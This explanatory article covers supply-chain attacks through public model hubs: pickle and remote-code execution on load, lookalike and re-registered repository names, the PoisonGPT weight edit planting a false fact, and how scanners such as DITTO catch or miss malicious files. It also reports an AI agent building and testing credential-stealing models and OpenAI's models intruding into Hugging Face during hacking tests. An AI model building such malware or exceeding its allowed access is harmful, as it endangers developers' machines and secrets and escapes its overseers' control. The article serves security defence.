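# Malicious and Tampered Models on Public Model Hubs

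## How loading a downloaded model can run an attacker's code

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload or download AI models. Training a large model from scratch costs more than most companies and universities can spend, so they start from one that somebody else has trained. They either use it as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. Hugging Face runs the largest hub, which had 3,273,389 public model repositories in late November 2026 (Düzgün, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). The chipmaker Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the platform open (Stanciuc, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, 2026). The sale had still not closed on 4 December, when the target was the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes,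 *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

A repository is one model's folder on a hub. It holds the weights (the numbers the model learned in training, stored in arrays called tensors), a configuration file that describes the model's structure, some documentation and sometimes Python code. Hugging Face stores repositories in a system based on git, the version-control tool programmers use for source code, so each repository has a history of changes and users can request any earlier version. To use a model, a developer calls a loading library, most commonly Hugging Face's own Transformers. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, one line of code downloads the configuration and the weights, builds a model with the right structure and loads the weights into it. The attacks below happen while that line runs.

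In *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2024) list twelve security risks that lie between the suppliers of training data and the users of a finished application. Risk 8, which is three sentences long, covers model hubs. They write that developers usually download their models from a hub, that attackers can easily bypass the hub's scans of uploads, and that downloads therefore need careful checking before fine-tuning. They support the claim about bypassing scans with a single study, a 2024 measurement of malicious code on model hubs by Zhao and colleagues. They call on application maintainers to strengthen scanning, especially for embedded operations that can reach a user's device.

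This statement of an open problem is fair but thin. It doesn't explain how a file of numbers could do anything to a computer. It is also imprecise about when to check a model, because a developer who checks it after loading but before fine-tuning may already have run the attacker's code. And it calls for action from people other than the hubs and the maintainers of the loading libraries, even though the code runs in those libraries.

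### The pickle machine

Serialization writes an object in a computer's memory to a file, and deserialization rebuilds the object from that file. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, was for years the usual way to store a model's weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. Python's own source code, in Android's copy, describes a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and it carries out each instruction, or opcode, once and in order until it reaches one named STOP. It keeps the values it is working on in a stack, where instructions add and remove items at the top, and keeps values it will need again in a separate store called the memo.

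Pickle's instruction language is limited, but it is dangerous because it can import and call Python functions. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the instructions that make this possible. GLOBAL and its newer form, STACK_GLOBAL, import the Python function or class with a given name and put it on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back.

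Both have honest uses. Take a file that rebuilds an ordered dictionary, a Python object that pairs names with values and keeps the pairs in sequence. PyTorch, the main library for building models, normally keeps a model's weights in just such a dictionary, with the name of each part of the network next to its tensor. For a tiny dictionary with two entries, and leaving out the memo, the stream runs like this:

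| Step | Instruction | What the machine does | The stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLOBAL, with the name of the ordered-dictionary class | Imports the class | The class |
| 2 | EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty set of arguments | The class, no arguments |
| 3 | REDUCE | Calls the class with those arguments | An empty ordered dictionary |
| 4 | MARK, then four values | Adds a marker, then two names, each with its number | The dictionary, the marker, the four values |
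| 5 | SETITEMS | Moves everything above the marker into the dictionary | The full dictionary |
| 6 | STOP | Returns the top item to the program that asked for it | Nothing |

An attacker would put the name of a function in step 1 and whatever it should act on in step 2. The plain pickle machine does not check that the name belongs to something suitable for building data. If it belongs to a function that starts other programs, REDUCE calls that function just as it would call the dictionary class. A pickle names constructors to call, and any other callable can take a constructor's place. The danger comes from this substitution, not from code inside the pickle, as Batchelder points out in *Pickle's nine flaws*.

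Limiting the attacker to functions that the victim's machine already has is a weak safeguard, because Python itself includes functions that run text as code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates one of them by inserting an instruction to run some extra, harmless code into a pickle that contains a short message. When the pickle is loaded, the extra code runs and the original message comes out intact. The intact message is the more troubling result for a defender, because it means a poisoned model can load without an error and give sensible answers. A user who finds that a model works has therefore learned nothing about whether it is safe.

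Machine learning settled on pickle mostly for convenience. Python is the field's main language, pickle comes with it, and it can store nearly any Python object without the developer having to describe the object's layout first. This suited researchers, whose models often consist of objects from several specialised libraries as well as tensors. PyTorch adopted pickle, and most of the field followed. Kellas and colleagues report that people have been publicising the risk since 2011. Python's documentation warns that the module "is not secure" and that users should unpickle only data they trust, but public hubs exist so that people can use files from strangers.

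Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025 about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained a pickle file. These repositories accounted for more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. That figure overstates the exposure somewhat, because most of those downloads went to repositories that also offered the weights in safetensors, a format that stores tensors and no instructions. Transformers loads the safetensors copy where it finds one. Repositories that offered the weights only as pickle files still drew over 400 million downloads a month.

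### Routes that need no pickle

Hugging Face's page on pickle recommends, among other precautions, loading weights saved by two rival libraries, TensorFlow and Flax, because the pickle problem does not affect them. This advice is right about pickle, but it does not guarantee safety from other formats. Kellas and colleagues name two others that can carry executable parts: TorchScript, which belongs to PyTorch, and H5, long the usual format of Keras, a neural-network library developed alongside TensorFlow.

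The best-known way to run an attacker's code through a Keras model is the Lambda layer. A neural network consists of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives. Keras provides the common kinds, but a Lambda layer runs a Python function that the developer supplies. When the developer saves the model, Keras can write the compiled function into the model file, and when somebody else loads the model, Keras rebuilds the function and runs it as part of the network. An attacker can therefore put their own function in the file instead of relying on one already on the victim's machine. Keras now has a safe mode, on by default, that blocks Keras from rebuilding such functions. According to Kellas and colleagues, almost all the malicious models that researchers had found on Hugging Face by 2025 used pickle rather than another format.

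An official feature of the Transformers library can also run an attacker's code. Transformers contains code for well-known model designs, but a researcher with a new design has to supply the code for it, and may put Python files in the repository alongside the weights. The configuration file specifies which of these files the library should use. This remote code can do anything the user's own programs can do, so the user must permit it through a setting, `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises turning it on only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read. Hugging Face also advises naming the exact version to load, because the owner of a repository can change the code after the user has read it.

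The permission setting protects users only if the library enforces it, and in 2026 that enforcement failed at least twice. The more serious case is listed as CVE-2026-4372 in the public catalogue of software flaws. The entry, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), describes how a single field in a model's configuration file could make Transformers download and run Python code from an attacker's repository, even when the user had left remote code off. It rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10.

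In *Unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection*, Pluto Security traces the flaw it found to three design decisions, none of them strange. First, Transformers copied every field of a downloaded configuration file into its own settings, including fields meant for internal use. Second, one of those internal fields set which version of the attention calculation the model would use (attention is the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another). Third, if that field's value looked like a repository address, the library downloaded a kernel, which is code meant to speed up the calculation, from that address and ran it. The library did not check the permission setting at any of these steps. The user saw no warning, and the model then loaded normally.

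The official entry lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0, released in August 2025, up to 5.3.0, and only on machines with an optional package for loading kernels. The narrower range is more credible because the firm traced the flaw to the change that introduced it. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of the affected versions during the roughly six months of exposure, but only about 1.7 million of the optional package. The smaller number is surely the better guide to how many systems were open to attack, although the firm may well be right that the package is common on machines with graphics processors, where the valuable passwords and data tend to be. In a note on the official entry dated 26 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

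Hugging Face released a fix on 4 March 2026, about ten days after the report. The corrected library ignores two internal fields when it reads a configuration file, and it requires the remote-code permission for any kernel from outside an official Hugging Face collection. Pluto Security accepts that this fixes the vulnerability but would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones covers only dangers that are already known. It also objects that the release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in only one line among routine changes, and that the official entry appeared 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the fix, the affected versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads.

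ZeroPath describes the second, simpler failure, CVE-2026-5241, a flaw in the part of Transformers that handles one model type. The library read the remote-code permission from the model's own configuration file and let it override the user's refusal, so an attacker could grant the permission in that file. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that three other libraries, published by Apple, Salesforce and Nvidia, could also run an attacker's code when they loaded a model file with malicious metadata, the descriptive information that accompanies the weights.

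### Two malicious models from an AI agent

One attack in November 2026 used several of these routes at once. On 24 November, a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a tuned version of Llama, Meta's family of language models. The repository contained a program for stealing credentials instead of usable weights. The security company JFrog reported the attack the same day, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the findings in detail.

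The attacker had set up several ways for the program to run. The configuration file pointed to malicious Python files, which would run before the library read any weights if the user had allowed remote code. Two pickle files contained the same program, but PyTorch 2.6 and later blocks them by default. The attacker also tried to use the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text a model receives. Transformers runs chat templates in a restricted environment that blocks this particular attack, but some servers run them without one.

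Once running, the program collected the passwords and keys that servers commonly keep in their settings, as well as access tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It then uploaded them as a new file to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. This suited the attacker because companies that download models already have to allow traffic to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting these companies' servers download from the hub but blocking them from writing to it.

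The first secrets the program stole were the attacker's own. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it ran on the machine that had produced it and posted that machine's secrets to the hub, including an API key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a multi-step job with little supervision, had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, which is designed for offensive hacking, and it was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

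The account then published nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a loader would handle them. About five hours after the first model, the attacker returned under a new name and published another, which had no weights. The repository contained no pickle file for a pickle scanner to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The malicious code was in an ordinary Python file, a type that many legitimate repositories also contain. It searched for the storage folders and database settings of what looks like one specific model-serving platform, so the attacker may have had a particular target. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. JFrog found that the two locations set aside for stolen data were empty, and no real victim is known.

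## Impersonation, hijacked repositories and altered models

The fake Llama model of November 2026 was harmless until somebody loaded it. Attackers therefore put much of their effort into offering models under names that users trust. Some choose a name that resembles a well-known one, and others take over a name or repository that people already use. An attacker can also change a model's answers by changing its weights, without putting any code in the files.

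### Lookalike names

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a downloadable model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Within weeks an account named Open-OSS offered a model with the same name. The AI security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in it on 7 May. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker had copied OpenAI's model card, the page that documents a model, almost word for word. The copy linked to OpenAI's genuine documentation.

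The fake card matched the original except that it told users to download the repository and run a script. Users ran the script themselves, so the attacker needed neither a pickle file nor the remote-code permission. The script printed fake training output, then fetched its real instructions from a public text-sharing site, which let the attacker change what it did without editing the repository. On Windows, it installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed silently. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran it on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password and key stored there.

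The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated both numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 504 had usernames consisting of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fitted neither pattern. Many real people choose names like these, but they would not make up 98.5% of a genuine group of users.

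This is strong evidence about the likes but weaker evidence about the downloads, for which HiddenLayer gives no breakdown. But a script can download the same file repeatedly, and the count averages nearly four downloads a second. The number of victims is unknown and probably far below 244,000. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories containing a nearly identical script on 24 April. Several used the names of popular model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed the Open-OSS repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

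A campaign that autumn relied on remote code instead. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, many presented as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors, which can also mine cryptocurrency. The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a mining program, disguised it as part of the operating system and removed any rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the machine.

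That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, and Hugging Face's automatic scans had not flagged it. Pluto Security warns that downloads are not the same as infections, which is supported by the attacker's main wallet having received only about $5,000. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first group of accounts, but the campaign continued with 19 new repositories within days.

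The best defence against a lookalike is to follow a link from the developer's own website instead of searching the hub, and to check the account name before the slash in the model's ID. Likes, download counts and trending positions are poor evidence of safety because attackers can fake them. A model from an unfamiliar account is also suspicious if it works only when the user runs a script or allows remote code.

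### Names that change hands

Checking a model's name does not protect users if someone else has taken over that name. A repository's address consists of a namespace (the account or organisation name) and the model's name, and programs commonly fetch models by this address alone. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone could register a namespace again after its owner had deleted the account. The new owner could then create a repository with the old model's name, and any program that still used the old address would fetch the new owner's files.

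Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 describe two ways an attacker can take over a model's address. In the first, the model disappears along with its owner's account. Programs that need it fail until the attacker recreates it, so someone may notice the problem. In the second, the owner transfers the model to a new account, perhaps after one company buys another, and then deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update their code. The redirect stops once someone else registers the old namespace and uploads a model with the same name. The second case is more dangerous because users are switched from the genuine model to the false one without an interruption.

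The researchers tried the attack on catalogues that cloud companies use to offer Hugging Face models to their customers. In Google's Vertex AI, they found models that Google had marked as ready to deploy even though the authors' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. They registered one of the missing account names and uploaded a model that would connect back to their servers. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the isolated environment in which it ran. The same method worked in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the permissions of the system serving the model and therefore initial access to a customer's Azure environment. Customers of either catalogue could have received a false model without visiting Hugging Face.

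Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, also listed several models with names open to reuse. A search of GitHub found thousands of vulnerable open-source projects, some of them well known. Saraf and Balassiano removed their test code afterwards and report no case of a criminal using the technique.

The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This helps, but the scan runs once a day, so an attacker has some time between scans. And if it checks only for missing authors, it will miss a name that a stranger has already registered. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no fix by either, and in September 2025 they still considered the risk open.

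A hub could remove most of this risk by never making a used name available again. The problem is old in software. In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos of the security company Sonatype calls it "repo-jacking by another name" and notes that some other platforms already keep placeholder packages to prevent such attacks.

Users can protect themselves by pinning a commit, which means requesting one saved version of a repository instead of the latest. Git calculates a commit's identifier from the files and their history, so a stranger who recreates the repository with different files cannot reproduce the identifier, and the download fails. A pin covers only one repository, so if the model's configuration points to Python files in another, the user has to pin that one too.

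Saraf and Balassiano also recommend carefully scanning any model that matters, then keeping a private copy. They advise developers to search their own code, including default settings and comments, for model addresses that a stranger could claim.

### Changes to a genuine repository

In 2024 HiddenLayer found a weakness in a Hugging Face service that converted pickle files into safetensors, which was meant to make models safer. A user entered a repository's address, and the service loaded the weights and saved them in the new format. A bot account then sent the result to the repository as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. HiddenLayer points out that users could submit repositories they did not own.

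The Safetensors conversion service on Hugging Face had to load each pickle file to convert it, so a malicious file could run code inside the service. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* shows that an attacker could use this to tamper with models that other people submitted, and to send pull requests in the bot's name to any repository on the platform. People converting private models also had to enter an access token, and HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* warns that an attacker could have stolen it.

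The attacker would still have needed each owner to accept the change, but this was probably little protection, because the request came from Hugging Face's own bot and nobody can review millions of altered numbers by reading them. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors library, had already listed the library's PyTorch conversion utility as vulnerable to code execution. The general fix for such a service is to run each conversion in a separate, disposable environment that holds no tokens, so that code in a malicious model cannot steal tokens or alter other models.

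A stolen access token gives an attacker more direct access. A token is a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password, and one with write permission lets its holder replace a model's files under the owner's name. Some people accidentally leave their tokens in public view. In July 2026 an AI agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials with write access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Owners can reduce the danger by giving programs read-only tokens wherever possible and replacing tokens regularly.

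The agent was part of a larger intrusion, in which an uploaded dataset ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July while the investigation was under way, reported no evidence that anyone had altered public models and advised users to replace their tokens.

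If the intruder had altered models, users would have had trouble noticing, because the hub supplies the files as well as the version history and account names that users rely on to judge them.

### Altered weights

The attacks described so far all run the attacker's code on the victim's computer. *PoisonGPT* (2023), a demonstration by the French company Mithril Security, instead made a model give a false answer. The company changed one fact in GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin when asked who first landed on the Moon. Mithril Security then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI.

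The company used Rank-One Model Editing, a published technique from research into how language models store facts. The technique treats one layer of the network like a lookup table, in which a pattern of numbers representing a subject retrieves another pattern representing what the model has learned about it. A small, calculated change to the layer's weights makes the chosen subject retrieve something else, while most other subjects retrieve nearly the same information as before. Because the edited model is still an ordinary set of weights, scanners that look for malicious code don't detect the change, and safer file formats don't prevent it.

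Mithril Security compared the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the edit was undetectable, because ToxiGen has no questions about the Moon landing. Defenders have much the same problem, since a test reveals a planted falsehood only if it covers the subject the attacker chose.

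A user with a trustworthy copy of the original model could detect the edit immediately by comparing the files. Without that copy, a changed file is little evidence of tampering, because people alter many models on the hub for legitimate reasons.

### Checking where a model came from

Düzgün found that the owner of the Mir2k models made them malicious only after uploading them, so a user who pinned an early version would have been protected. But pinning does not verify that the chosen version is genuine.

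Hugging Face offers two partial defences against impersonation. It marks some organisations as verified, which helps users tell a company's real account from an imitation, but the label does not cover individual files. It also supports signed commits, because Git lets people enter any name as the author of a change. A developer can add a cryptographic signature made with a private key that only the developer should hold, and Hugging Face displays a badge beside the commit if the signature matches a key registered to the account. An attacker with a stolen token could still upload an unsigned change, and users would have to notice the missing badge.

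The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, has a more complete method, a model-signing tool whose first stable version it released in April 2025. For each of the model's files, the tool calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hashes and check them against the signed list. Developers can sign with their own key or use Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an existing login, such as a company email account, and records the signature in a public log.

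A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the signer signed, and that the signer controlled a particular key or login at the time. The user still has to know which signer to expect, because whoever uploaded the fake Privacy Filter could have validly signed it as Open-OSS. A signature also does not prove that the signer was honest or competent, or that the model is harmless.

| How the user gets a bad model | Pinned commit | Signature checked against the expected developer |
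|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | No help, because the user pins the fake | Exposes the fake |
| Re-registered name | Download fails | Exposes the false model |
| Stolen access token | User keeps the earlier version | Exposes the change, unless the thief can also sign as the developer |
| Compromised hub | Helps only if the user checks the files independently | Exposes the change if the user runs the check outside the hub |
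| Developer's own bad weights or code | No help | No help, because the signature is valid |

Most models are still unsigned. Nvidia began signing the models in its NGC catalogue in 2025, but Hugging Face does not require signatures, and Transformers does not check for them when it loads a model. For now, signing protects only users who run a separate check on models that their developers have signed.

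## What hub scanners find and what they miss

Most models have no signature to check, so many users depend on the hub's scans. A model scanner inspects a model file for dangerous content before anyone loads it. Hugging Face shows results from several scanners, and their makers disagree about what counts as dangerous.

### How Hugging Face checks an upload

The hub scans every file in a repository at each commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. This can take a few minutes. A file has no badge while its scan is pending or if the scan fails, so a missing badge does not mean the file is clean.

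One of the scanners is ClamAV, a free, general-purpose antivirus program. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, announced in 2025 that the program could now detect dangerous content in common pickle-based model files, and that Cisco would scan every public file uploaded to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's page on pickle still has an outdated warning that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits.

PickleScan reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them, extracts the names of the functions and classes the file would import, and compares them with lists of safe and dangerous names. Hugging Face shows the imports beside the file and highlights any that look suspicious. The method is fast and catches a file that openly imports a function for starting other programs, but it checks only the function's name, not what the file does with it. Hugging Face maintains the lists on a best-effort basis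 and tells users that the check is "not 100% foolproof".

Two commercial scanners cover more formats, including Keras models. Protect AI's Guardian checks the files of public repositories for pickle, Keras and other exploits, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. JFrog (2025) says its scanner, which Hugging Face added in March 2025, extracts embedded code, turns it back into readable Python and analyses how it uses each suspicious function, whereas scanners usually just search for embedded code. JFrog's scanner also reads configuration files. In October 2025 Hugging Face added results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that analyses files for malware, and each file's page links to a public report.

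The labels have changed over the years, but they amount to a clean result, a warning and something in between. "Unsafe" means roughly that a scanner found something on its list of dangers, and "caution" that it found something it could not clear. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the labels of 8,859 pickle files in popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. Hugging Face had marked 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Another 685 files had no valid result. A third of the labelled files were therefore marked "caution", which gives a user little to act on.

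None of these labels blocks a download. If one file in a repository is unsafe, Hugging Face displays a warning, but JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* notes that users can still download and run the model at their own risk. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the warning as "a little tag" for people browsing the hub. A developer whose program fetches the model by its address may never see the warning. Companies have to buy automatic blocking. Protect AI offers it to Guardian customers, and JFrog sells a proxy that sits between a company's machines and the hub. Hugging Face removes malicious models, but often only after someone reports them.

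### Why the counts differ so much

Estimates of the number of malicious models on the hub range from about ten to tens of thousands, mostly because researchers and companies have counted different things.

In early 2024 JFrog, which had been scanning new uploads several times a day, reported about 100 malicious models. It said the count excluded false positives and covered only models with "real, harmful payloads". But in the same report, JFrog said most of the "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that they could run code, for example by opening the calculator on a Mac. In *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a news report carried by TNN Support, JFrog put the number of "truly malicious" models at ten.

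Some flagged models are hard to classify as attacks or research. One model gave a remote server control of the machine that loaded it, but the server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, so the model's author may have been a researcher. A similar model carried a notice telling people not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine full of fake secrets to the server to see what its operator would do. No commands arrived, and the connection ended after a day. Such a model is dangerous to anyone who loads it, whatever its author intended, and some users reported loading one.

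Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) made the most careful count in *Models Are Codes*, working with the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. They scanned 705,991 models on a copy of Hugging Face, nearly all those publicly accessible in July 2024. Their program, MalHug, searched model files for risky functions and Keras Lambda layers, then recovered the code behind them. It traced how data moved through that code, looking for combinations such as a function that reads a machine's secrets and another that sends data over the internet. It also compared the code with patterns from known attacks. Experienced researchers then reviewed the results by hand.

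MalHug found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800. Pickle or a closely related format was used in 76 of them, and Lambda layers in the other 15. Some gave an attacker remote control of the machine, while others were harmless demonstrations. The true number could be higher, because nobody knew in advance which models were malicious and so could not measure how many MalHug missed.

The study by Zhao and colleagues does not show that attackers can easily bypass hub scans, although Hu and colleagues cited it for that claim in 2024. Zhao and colleagues compared MalHug with PickleScan and other tools by listing their features. They did not run the other tools on the 91 models to see how many got through. They also encountered no models that disguised their code to defeat this sort of analysis, though they thought such models might exist. They argued, without testing it, that a scanner that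 only checks function names could be fooled. That was a sensible prediction, and later cases confirmed it.

According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025, and had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. If each of those models has its own repository, 3.7% of the repositories had issues, nearly 300 times the share Zhao and colleagues found. The gap is mostly due to Protect AI's broader definition of unsafe, which includes any ability to run arbitrary code, whatever the code is for. A harmless model with a Lambda layer can therefore count as an issue.

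In model formats that developers can extend, Guardian accepts only standard or verified components. Its maker argues that harmful code can look innocent, so a scanner cannot safely clear a model by inspecting the code. Some evidence supports this approach. Guardian flagged models affected by a serious Keras flaw before anyone had publicly disclosed it, and a scanner that looked only for known attacks would probably have passed them.

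In March 2025, JFrog examined the models that Hugging Face had marked unsafe because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of them harmless. Many of these false positives involved `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. YOLO, a popular family of object-detection models, uses it while loading to find one of its own functions. An attacker could use it to find a function that runs commands, so scanners flagged both uses. JFrog also counted over 28,000 models marked suspicious, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, and argued that users had learned to ignore the label.

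In a press release the same day, JFrog (2025) added that its scanner had found 25 malicious models that no other scanner on the hub had identified. JFrog and Protect AI both sell scanners, so their figures serve as marketing as well as research. They can help sell scanners by showing a large number of issues on the hub or a high rate of false positives from rival products. JFrog also decided which models counted as truly malicious.

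Independent studies nevertheless support its main complaint. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in pickle files, none of them malicious. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 popular files that Hugging Face had marked unsafe, most of them YOLO models, and found every one harmless. That inspection came more than a year after JFrog's article, so the problem persisted even after better scanners arrived.

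### Why scanners miss malicious models

A false negative occurs when a scanner passes a dangerous model as safe. One of the two main causes is that a list of dangerous functions is never complete. Python and its libraries contain a huge number of functions, and an attacker needs only one that can run code and is missing from the list. JFrog describes a model that Hugging Face had marked safe even though it fetched and loaded a second, malicious model. The function it used was a normal part of the Transformers library and had no obvious connection with running commands. Adding more names to the list would catch more attacks like this, but would also flag more harmless models.

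A scanner can also miss malicious code if it reads a file differently from the program that loads it. Machine-learning libraries accept pickle data in many kinds of packaging, and a scanner usually has its own code for finding and interpreting that data. Where that code differs from the loader's, the scanner can skip instructions that the loader will run.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site had not marked as unsafe. Each contained code that connected to an attacker's server and gave the attacker control of the machine. PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face used, had to parse a whole file before judging it, whereas a loader runs each instruction as it reaches it. A file could therefore cause an error in PickleScan and still run an attacker's code when loaded.

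The danger was probably small. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the two models as the attacker had packaged them, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than a live attack. The company reported them on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed PickleScan to handle such files. This fixed one difference between the scanner and the loader, but others can still arise because the two are separate programs that each read the file in their own way.

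A hub or a company can limit the damage by treating a failed scan as a bad result. On Hugging Face, the only sign of a failed scan is a missing badge, which is easy to overlook. Better pickle parsing also does not help against attacks in ordinary Python files, such as the cryptocurrency miners of autumn 2026 and the AI agent's second model.

### Following what the file does

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues introduced in October 2026, addresses both causes of misses in pickle files and tries to reduce false positives. It first gives the model to the library that would normally load it, such as PyTorch. The library unpacks the file, so DITTO does not need its own way to find the pickle data. DITTO then intercepts the instructions just before the library would run them.

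DITTO then works through the file's instructions in an emulated pickle machine. It carries out routine steps, such as building a list. When an instruction would import, call or alter something that isn't on a list of approved items, DITTO skips it, puts a symbol in place of the result and records which values would have gone into it. If a later instruction uses that symbol, DITTO records the connection. The resulting history shows where each suspicious object came from and what the file would have done with it.

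A full history averages 2,995 steps per model. DITTO starts from the suspicious steps, works backwards through everything they depend on, and discards the rest, which leaves 404 steps on average. A language model, by default the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the remaining steps, describes how the file uses each suspicious function, and classifies the file as likely benign or likely malicious, with reasons. In one malicious model, DITTO cut 258 steps to two: the import of a function that runs text as code, and the call that gave it the attacker's text. In a YOLO model, the same process shows that `getattr` fetches an ordinary part of the network, and DITTO does not flag the model.

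Qin and colleagues tested DITTO and three open-source scanners (PickleScan, Protect AI's ModelScan and Trail of Bits' Fickling) on 959 benign and 92 malicious models.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 score | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.2 |
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
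| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious files that the scanner flags. It is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only if both are high. DITTO flagged all 92 malicious models and, on average over three runs, about seven benign ones, so its precision was about 93% and its recall was 100%.

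The error rates in the table leave out files that a scanner could not read, which makes the older tools look more accurate than they are. The clearest case is PickleScan, whose 0% miss rate excludes seven malicious files that Qin and colleagues had packaged in ways known to cause trouble. ModelScan and Fickling could not scan those files either. Counting them as misses would raise PickleScan's miss rate to at least 7.6%. In an earlier test by the same researchers, PickleScan also wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models (25.1%).

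DITTO's lead over these three tools is large enough to be convincing, but the test has limits. It did not include Guardian or JFrog's commercial scanner, which also analyses how a model uses a function. Qin and colleagues designed DITTO after studying how older scanners failed on 715 of the same 1,051 files, so the test partly reused files that had informed the design. With only 92 malicious files, a scanner that caught them all could still have a true miss rate of about 3%, even if those files were typical of future attacks.

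The choice of language model also made a large difference. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of DeepSeek, DITTO missed 24 malicious models, all obvious demonstrations that did something harmless such as printing a message. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. Across the three runs with DeepSeek, DITTO raised 20 false alarms. In seven, the language model correctly described the file as harmless but still labeled it malicious. In the other 13, it did not have enough information to be sure.

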